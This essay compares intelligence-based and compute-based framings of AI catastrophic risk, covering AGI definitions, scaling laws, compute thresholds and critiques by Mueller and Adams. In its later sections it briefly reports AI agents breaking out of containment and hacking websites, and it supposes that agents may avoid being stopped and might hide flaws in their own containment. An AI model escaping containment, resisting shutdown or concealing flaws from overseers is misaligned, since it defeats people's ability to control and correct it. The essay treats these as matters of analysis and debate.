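# General intelligence or computation: two ways to frame the risk from AI

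## The two framings and the terms they use

Many researchers, company executives and politicians believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could end human control of the world or human life. They describe the source of the danger in two ways. In the first, which is about intelligence, machines will match people at most mental work and then surpass them, and people will be unable to control something more intelligent than they are. In the second, which is about computation, companies train AI models with increasing amounts of computing power, the models gain abilities as the amount grows, and some of those abilities are dangerous. Many people use both descriptions, sometimes in one sentence, but the two require different measurements, which affects when people become alarmed and what they propose to do.

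Both descriptions fit GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It also reported that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) at a site in Texas. People who focus on general intelligence will ask whether Astra really equals a person, while people who focus on computation will ask how large the run was and what a run ten times larger would produce. Australian specialists disputed that Astra equals a person, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

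A framing, in this debate, is a choice of which property of AI to treat as the source and measure of its risk. The choice affects research, because people who focus on general intelligence will study goals and reasoning, while people who focus on computation will study how abilities change with the size of the training run. It also affects whether forecasters try to predict when a machine will equal a human being or extend the trend in computing power and ask what the extra power will make possible. The difference is clearest in policy, because a law must specify when it applies. It can apply when a system is "generally intelligent", which somebody must judge, or when its training passes a set number of operations, which the developer can calculate in advance.

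### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to learn and do well across a wide range of tasks. Attempts to define it more exactly have taken three approaches, which have not led to a single definition.

The most common approach compares machines with people. AGI then usually means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all of it, but the definitions vary considerably. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026), uses a labour-market test: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad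 abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, each weighted at 10%, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. The adult-comparison definition leaves out autonomous action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, while OpenAI's charter requires it. This difference matters for catastrophic risk because a model that acts on its own poses different problems from one that answers questions. The equal weights are also a poor fit for judging that risk. Hearing and musical judgment count as much as reasoning, though a system with no sense of rhythm could still be dangerous in chemistry.

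Researchers at Google DeepMind defined levels of general intelligence rather than a single threshold. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes them, a general system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The company returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), arguing that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare models robustly with people. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

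Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older and more technical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain this. Statisticians calculate g as the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this statistical regularity from the stronger claim that g is a real capacity that causes the scores. The regularity does not establish that claim, because, as Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed, the same correlations can arise if the mind consists of many small processes and different tests draw on overlapping samples of them.

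Krakauer applied the method to AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. Across 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for models from late 2024 on, when developers began releasing models specialised in long reasoning. The 64% figure rests on only four models. Broad improvement could also explain the high shares, because developers worked on everything and newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which alone produces strong correlations. The data therefore give little support to the idea that machine intelligence is a single faculty that grows. And g cannot show how close a machine is to being dangerous, because it describes differences within a group of test-takers and has no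 meaning for a single system.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings at all. Informally, intelligence for them is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula makes each part of that phrase precise:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, where the total reward can never exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe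 counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments.

Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level. It gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the rest, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher, because it gets a little reward in almost every environment.

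Legg and Hutter acknowledge that Υ can only be approximated for an actual model, because no program can calculate K in general. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the general approach. The choice of weights matters because, with these weights, an agent that was superb in the one messy environment where people live could score below an agent that was good at many toy problems, even though the first agent is the one people would have reason to fear.

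### Where the two framings come from

The worry about machine intelligence can be traced to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) follows the idea through the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in 1993 as the "singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its most influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which combines an equation for how fast such growth might go with an argument about control. Eden stresses that the fear in this tradition is mostly that a very capable system could ruin people without malice, in pursuit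 of something else.

The computational framing starts from hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power and projected when affordable computers would match it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later based his forecasts on a similar projection. In Eden's comparison, both traditions predict acceleration, but the accelerating quantity is intelligence for Good and computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil.

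Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, drew a lesson about research methods from the growth in computing power. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he looked back over seventy years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, and others kept overtaking them with general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* cautions that Sutton advised scaling up when one can, but did not claim that it is always the most efficient path. His essay is advice to researchers and makes no argument about danger, but it gave people who were already worried about AI a reason to track computing power.

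### Counting compute

In AI, "compute" means computing resources. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

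Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these quantities, counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it.

Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that make up the training text). To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which accounts for the other 4. The rule holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time,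 N is the number of active parameters.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Those are roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose training compute Epoch AI puts at just under 10^25 FLOP. Training it in a week would take about 33,000 A100s running at top speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. Using the model takes far less compute, about 2 × N, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token. It would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its use had taken as much compute as its training. Popular services do use a lot of compute in total. One estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute.

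Converting Astra's 100,000 GPUs into FLOP requires knowing the type of chip, the length of the run and the speed the chips actually reached. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some eighty times the worked example. It also finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

What the operations buy, in the first instance, is better prediction. During training a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next. A scaling law is a measured regularity by which loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. Developers use such laws to extrapolate from small, cheap models to the loss of a large one, as Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling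 Law Estimation*, explain. The best-known law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. Epoch AI refitted it to their data and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger and the third as it reads more. For the 70-billion-parameter example the sum is about 1.93. Make the model ten times larger and give it ten times the text, at a hundred times the compute, and the sum falls to about 1.87. Put another way, the model goes from being as unsure as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to someone choosing among 6.5. (Both cases lie far outside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so the shape of the curve deserves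 more trust than the decimals.)

The formula gives a model's average error over text. It doesn't predict which abilities, such as chess, chemistry or deception, will appear at a loss of 1.87. Researchers disagree about how well they can predict performance even on ordinary tests, which the literature calls "downstream tasks". Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) are optimistic in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*.

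### From compute to risk

Those who treat compute as a measure of danger argue that more compute gives lower loss, lower loss brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk. Heim and Koessler defend using compute in regulation, but even they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of these three correlations is perfect.

Compute and loss are the most closely connected, but the connection still depends on how a developer uses the compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to three technical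 details, including how the earlier team had counted the compute used by the model's last layer. A developer who followed the earlier advice got a worse model for the same number of FLOP.

Capability follows loss less closely. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although for some of these the trend reversed with further scaling. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Developers also improve models after the main training run, through reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success at tasks) and other methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

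Astra is a good test because it came from OpenAI's largest training run. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61 on a general index of intelligence, the same as the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a gain from 162 to 166 on a different index, with a record score in mathematics but a lower score in software engineering than a rival, Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on one very hard set of mathematics problems. Each index is an average over a particular choice of tests, so neither index result shows that the extra compute was wasted. But the results do show that someone who knew only the relative size of the two runs could not have predicted where the new model would be better, or by how much.

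Finally, risk depends not only on the model but also on who wants to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. The same capability can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on who has it. Fried reported that OpenAI judged Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, and that it limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

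A person who starts from intelligence skips the first two links and tries to assess capability directly, but the last link is just as weak. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The owner of the data centre can also check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Both the EU and California have written compute thresholds into law.

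The chain also shifts with time, because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Suppose a certain level of performance takes 10^25 FLOP this year, and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year. Next year 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP will be enough, and the year after that 1.1 × 10^24. A developer who still uses 10^25 FLOP two years from now will have a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 with the old methods, a figure that specialists call effective compute. If the developer also uses five times as many FLOP each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and someone who counts only operations misses the threefold gain from better methods.

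### Three meanings of "computation"

People in this debate may use "computation" to mean a resource, namely the number of operations a developer uses, measured in FLOP or in dollars.

"Computation" can also mean an industry and its infrastructure: the chips, the data centres, their electricity supply and the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats computation this way, estimating how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Governments can act on computation in this sense by inspecting data centres or refusing export licences for chips.

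Mathematicians use "computation" in another sense, for the theory of what machines can compute and what resources they need to do it. No computer can calculate certain quantities, including Legg and Hutter's K. Other problems are solvable in principle, but the compute they require grows very fast with their size. If a search takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, doubling the available compute raises the largest manageable size by just 1, and a thousandfold increase raises it by about 10. Such results limit what more compute can achieve, however many data centres the industry builds. But a proof that the hardest cases of a problem are intractable leaves open whether a model can find good enough answers to the cases that come up in practice, which is all a dangerous system would need.

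## Two arguments for talking about computing instead of intelligence: Mueller and Adams

Milton Mueller and Keith Adams both want people to talk about computing instead of general intelligence, but they mean different things by computing. Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who directs its Internet Governance Project (IGP), means the industry and its infrastructure. Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, means the mathematical theory of what machines can compute and what resources that takes. Neither accepts that AI threatens human survival or wants governments to limit training runs, so both use a computational framing without the policies that usually go with it.

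### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller released a first version of his critique in 2024, and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published it in December 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025), with a subtitle that calls AGI an illusion. He argues that scenarios in which an AGI overpowers humanity depend on three fallacies. They assume that the machine becomes good at everything (limitless generality), that it wants something people don't want (anthropomorphism), and that it has the power to get it (omnipotence).

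Limitless generality is the belief that a machine can have an all-purpose faculty like the human mind, with no natural stopping point. Mueller answers it partly by citing Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Wiener observed that a machine can teach itself only if it has a clear criterion of success. A chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times because the rules determine who won each game. No rule determines whether someone has governed a country well, so a machine can't learn to govern through the same kind of practice. If Wiener is right, self-teaching will take machines far in some fields and nowhere in others, and success at chess or coding is weak evidence that machines will succeed at everything.

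IGP's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) describes anthropomorphism as attributing human-like goals, desires and a motive for self-preservation to machines. Animals try to stay alive because evolution eliminated the ones that didn't. A computer program has no such history, and being good at calculation doesn't give it that motive. Anyone who thinks a very capable machine will resist being switched off therefore has to explain where the resistance comes from.

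The omnipotence fallacy is the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Even a brilliant plan to seize a country's power stations needs access, equipment and people who cooperate. Human history gives Mueller some support, since the most intelligent people have rarely been the most powerful.

Mueller also thinks the idea of AGI leads to bad policy. He argues that it draws attention away from the harms of particular AI products and creates a climate of fear in which governments regulate too much and centralize control over the digital economy.

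### AI as distributed computing

Mueller proposes dropping the term "AI" as well. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), he calls it an unscientific label for many different applications of computing. These applications rely on a global system with four components: computing devices, networks, data and software. A chatbot's software, for example, is trained on text that people put online and runs on chips in a data centre, and its answers reach the user over a network. Progress in AI has followed improvements in all four components.

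A later version, "It's Just Distributed Computing", argues that the policy problems are also old. Mueller uses three case studies to show that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since its rise, and that it caused the same complaints then as it does now. In an interview for AI lab TL;DR's *Why Regulating AI Misses the Point*, he gives the example of search engines in the 1990s, which sent programs to scan websites and ranked the results automatically. People complained about bias and false information. He suggests testing any claim that AI is causing a problem by replacing "AI" with "computing" and seeing whether the sentence makes just as much sense.

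The test works well for misinformation but less well for a claim such as "AI may find flaws in software faster than people can repair them", because computers existed for decades before they could do this on their own. A new capability can create a new problem even if it comes from an old industry.

Mueller wants governments to regulate applications one at a time. If police misuse facial recognition, for example, he would regulate police practice and leave the technology alone. A hospital that uses machine learning for diagnosis raises different problems and needs different rules. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar position. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate species. But Narayanan and Kapoor keep the word "AI" and stress that a normal technology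 can still transform society.

Mueller's view that AI is just computing leads him to oppose rules about computing power. He argues that if AI is a function of the whole digital system, then anyone who wants to control AI capabilities in advance has to control the whole system, including chip production, cloud services, data and the distribution of software. He examined five proposals for governing AI, matched each to the components it would affect, and concluded that together they amount to "total control of distributed computing". He considers such control unworkable, and thinks that if it did work, it would endanger free expression and competition.

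Advocates of compute regulation accept part of this. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that careless regulation could harm privacy and the economy and could centralize power. But advocates would answer that Mueller exaggerates what regulators need to control. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP affects only the few companies that can afford such a training run, not everyone else's computers. At top speed, about 53,000 A100 chips would need a week to complete a run of that size.

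But Mueller's argument gets stronger over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes such a run today will take about 220 of those chips for a week in five years, which is within reach of many companies and universities. To keep that capability out of general use, a regulator will have to monitor a growing share of the world's computers. Regulators can avoid this problem by keeping the threshold high if they want only to examine the most advanced models.

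He makes a similar argument against a moratorium on AI development. IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats it in response to a June 2026 post in which Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In this argument, the United States, China, Russia and other powers don't trust one another enough to stop, and they would not open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors could detect cheating, nobody could force a large state to comply. An effective pause would require surveillance of computing worldwide. IGP also fears that talk of catastrophe will encourage the US government to treat AI as a weapon, as it treated encryption in the 1970s.

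Application-by-application regulation has its own weakness with general-purpose models. When a police force uses facial recognition, a court can hold its officers responsible. But if an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) escapes its test environment, no user has chosen an application yet. Mueller could reply that laws on negligence and computer intrusion already cover the developer. Those laws mostly operate after the damage, which is adequate for most harms but useless for the largest ones. Mueller denies that regulators can prevent a technology's harms in advance. Governments do approve medicines and aircraft designs before anyone sells them, but that is regulation of specific products with specific uses, which is the kind he prefers.

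### Mueller's premises and the agents of 2026

Much of Mueller's critique dates from a time when AI mostly answered questions. By September 2026, AI agents had given both sides new evidence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalled that sceptical computer scientists used to say they would be alarmed by AI agents that broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and by AI that solved the great open problems of mathematics. He wrote that these things had now happened. In the same month, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

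AI's most dramatic advances of the year were in mathematics, and they fit Wiener's observation surprisingly well. A program called Lean can check a formal proof line by line and accept or reject it, which gives a machine as clear a criterion of success as the rules of chess do. Mueller can therefore fairly say that these advances are not evidence of an all-purpose ability.

But many dangerous activities have clear criteria too. An attacker can tell whether a break-in succeeded, and a program can check whether a copy of itself is running on another machine. A system could become superhuman at such tasks and remain poor at governing a country. IGP conceded in June 2026 that the ability of Anthropic's Claude to find software vulnerabilities creates real cybersecurity risks. So the danger could remain even if Mueller is right about generality. Some people who fear catastrophe say their argument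 never needed general intelligence.

Wiener's views also fit awkwardly with Mueller's argument. In 1960 he warned that people who give a machine a purpose, and can't interfere effectively once it is running, had better be sure that the purpose is the one they really want. The lack of a clear criterion limits what a machine can learn, but it also makes it easier for the machine to learn the wrong thing. Developers use a rough criterion instead, such as the approval of human raters, and a machine can learn to satisfy it without doing what people wanted.

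The charge of anthropomorphism is harder to defend in the case of the agents that broke out of containment. Mueller's best reply is that their behaviour can be explained without desires. People built the agents, trained them to complete tasks and gave them tools, and software that gets around an obstacle is doing what its training rewarded. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the behaviour safer. A chess program defends its queen without wanting to keep it, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. Similarly, an agent may avoid being stopped because it couldn't then finish its task. Mueller's opponents need only this pattern of behaviour for their argument, whether or not it should be called a goal.

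Mueller's case remains strongest on omnipotence. The agents ran on hardware that people owned, powered and could disconnect, and no agent took control of an army or a government. Amodei's warning was a forecast, and Franzen, who reports it, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. But an agent could cause a catastrophe with much less than "unlimited control". Mueller's own framework suggests why, because it describes devices, networks, data and software that reach into nearly every institution. An agent could do enormous harm by disrupting a large part of that system, even if it controlled nothing outside it. The important question is then how well people can defend and repair the system, which Mueller's emphasis on infrastructure helps answer.

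### Adams: hardness instead of intelligence

In *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* (2026), which the venture capital firm Pebblebed published in April, Adams starts by saying that computer science has no concept of intelligence that would let people prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. Abbreviations such as AGI sound technical but are just as vague. The meaning also shifts, since researchers once counted compilers (programs that translate code for a machine to run) as AI and stopped once everyone understood them. Adams concludes that an estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity is "a type error, not a number".

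He overstates one point, because Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is mathematically exact and people can prove theorems with it. But no program can calculate an actual system's score, so his complaint about testing is still valid.

Adams proposes to talk about hardness, a term from computational complexity theory, which measures how many steps and how much memory problems require. The theory's results cover every possible method of solving a problem, including methods nobody has thought of, so a proof that no efficient method exists would also apply to a superintelligence. Adams thinks that people who argue about superintelligence start by assuming it has godlike powers of calculation and then discuss only whether it could act in the physical world. He wants to challenge that assumption. He also suggests using hard problems as obstacles for AI, as cryptographers do when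 they design a code that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem.

His first example is the travelling-salesman problem: find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that point. Ten cities have 181,440 tours and twenty have about 6 × 10^16. A method from 1962 avoids checking each tour by storing the best routes through smaller groups of cities, and it takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. For a machine that checks a billion tours or performs a billion steps per second, the times are approximately:

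| Cities | Checking every tour | Method of 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 140 trillion years | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 2 × 10^63 years | 130,000 years |

The better method is practical for thirty cities but not for sixty. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the shortest tour.

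The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which one can efficiently check a proposed proof of "yes". "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 miles?" is in NP because anyone given such a tour can add up the distances. One can efficiently translate any question in NP into a question about tours, so a fast method for planning tours would also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, logic and design.

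### Proved limits and assumed limits

The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. This doesn't prove that it takes a long time to solve, because every problem in NP might be easy. Whether they all are is the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer efficiently. Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

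Adams acknowledges this, describing the possibility of an efficient method as a very small pinhole and saying that all serious people who study the question believe P ≠ NP. But he also writes of boxes that no intelligence can escape, and only a proved limit would justify that phrase. An assumed limit rests partly on people having searched for a way past it and failed, so the searcher's ability matters after all. In autumn 2026, AI models became much better at searching than anyone had been before, and they proved some limits and overturned others.

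Adams's view gained its best support on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables work similarly, with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it efficiently. The permanent has no minus signs, and the new theorem establishes that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of rows.

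No amount of intelligence will remove this limit, but it is modest. As *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains, Anthropic's version shows that the calculation needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) steps, while the best known method takes about 2^n. If the constant hidden by Ω were 1, with natural logarithms, the proved minimum would not exceed n³ until the table had more than 500 billion rows. The true difficulty may be far greater, but that is still an assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use operations other than arithmetic, such as inspecting the binary digits of the numbers.

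Other proofs that month settled how hard certain problems are. OpenAI proved that the fastest possible way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that many specialists had been confident the true figure was close to n². The same post describes a result on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method had taken about N log N steps. OpenAI reduced this to about N times the square root of log N, in a model that counts simple linear operations, and proved that no method can do better. For a signal with a million values, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants.

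Some assumed limits turned out to be false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two hypotheses that researchers had used for years to argue that other problems were hard. The first was that 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero, requires a number of steps that grows essentially as n². The second was that all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, requires about n³ steps. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

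Those reductions are tiny in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra steps the more complicated method needs. Both problems were also easy by Adams's standard, which counts n² and n³ as efficient. But researchers had considered the hypotheses reliable enough to base other results on, and the first serious search by a very capable machine disproved both.

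A result at the end of October was closer to Adams's own examples, which include the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes a logical formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst cases of a standard version, 3-SAT, need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and OpenAI announced its own refutation.

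This did not make 3-SAT easy, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still faster than every fixed power of n. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's method just tries every possibility until the formula reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. An AI would therefore gain nothing by running this method, and a safety measure that depended on the difficulty of 3-SAT would be as strong in practice as before.

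These results most weaken Adams's appeal to what serious people believe about P and NP, because in 2026 experts turned out to be wrong about several related questions. Yet Aaronson, who followed the news closely, still thinks the central assumption, P ≠ NP, is very likely true. His confidence fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

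### Worst cases and good enough answers

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would concern only worst cases. It would show that no efficient method finds the shortest tour for every list of cities, but a delivery company needs good tours only for the lists it has. In 2006 a program called Concorde found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 points in a problem from computer chip design. Someone who accepts a slightly longer tour can solve larger problems. When the direct route between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one, and common methods usually do far better.

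Approximation can also be hard, which Adams could use in his defence. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains, this implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof means that no efficient method can guarantee more for every network unless P = NP. So there is a limit on how good an efficient approximation can be, but in this case the limit is fairly high.

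This matters for the risk from AI because few of the actions people fear require solving the worst case of a problem perfectly. People built nuclear weapons and spread computer viruses without an efficient solution to the travelling-salesman problem. An AI that breaks into a computer through a programming mistake doesn't have to break its encryption. Limits that apply to everyone are also of little use in judging whether machines will outperform people. Chess on ever larger boards is intractable for both, yet machines reliably beat people at ordinary chess.

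Adams's argument works better against the most extreme scenarios, such as those in which an AI works out a perfect plan for taking over the world, or designs an unprecedented machine by pure thought and gets it right the first time. Such feats may well involve hard problems for which approximate answers are inadequate. If so, the AI would need time, the chance to make mistakes, and experiments, which people could notice. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly become omnipotent, and it supports Mueller's third objection, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that proceeds by trial and error.

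### Cryptography as a model for safety

Adams models his proposal to build obstacles out of hard problems on cryptography, and he writes that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will defeat cryptography. But a code needs problems that are hard in nearly every instance, not just in the worst cases, because each user generates a new key and all of them want protection. The problems must also become easy for whoever holds the key. P ≠ NP guarantees neither property. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and in one of them P ≠ NP is true but typical instances are easy, so secure codes are impossible. Aaronson's *Every call* (2026) says that P ≠ NP is necessary for this kind of cryptography but not sufficient. Actual codes depend on further assumptions about particular problems, and nobody has proved those assumptions either.

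Aaronson wrote on November 27 that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in breaking codes that would not put any code now in use in imminent danger. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They had informed the US government of weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

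Those events weaken the claim that cryptography is safe from strong AI, although how much depends on findings that remain private. They also show a difficulty with using hard problems to contain an AI. The designers would choose a problem because nobody has found a way to solve it, but the contained AI might be the best in the world at finding one.

Adams could reasonably answer that cryptographers state their assumptions precisely, so when one fails they know which codes depend on it and can switch to others or use longer keys. Nobody can do the same with a claim that an AI is "not yet generally intelligent", because people disagree about what would make it false. But the cryptographers' method works only if someone learns of the failure and has time to replace the code. In December 2026 they had that time because the companies whose models found the weaknesses chose to report them, whereas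 an AI that found a flaw in its own containment might not report it.

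## Whether the argument for catastrophe needs general intelligence

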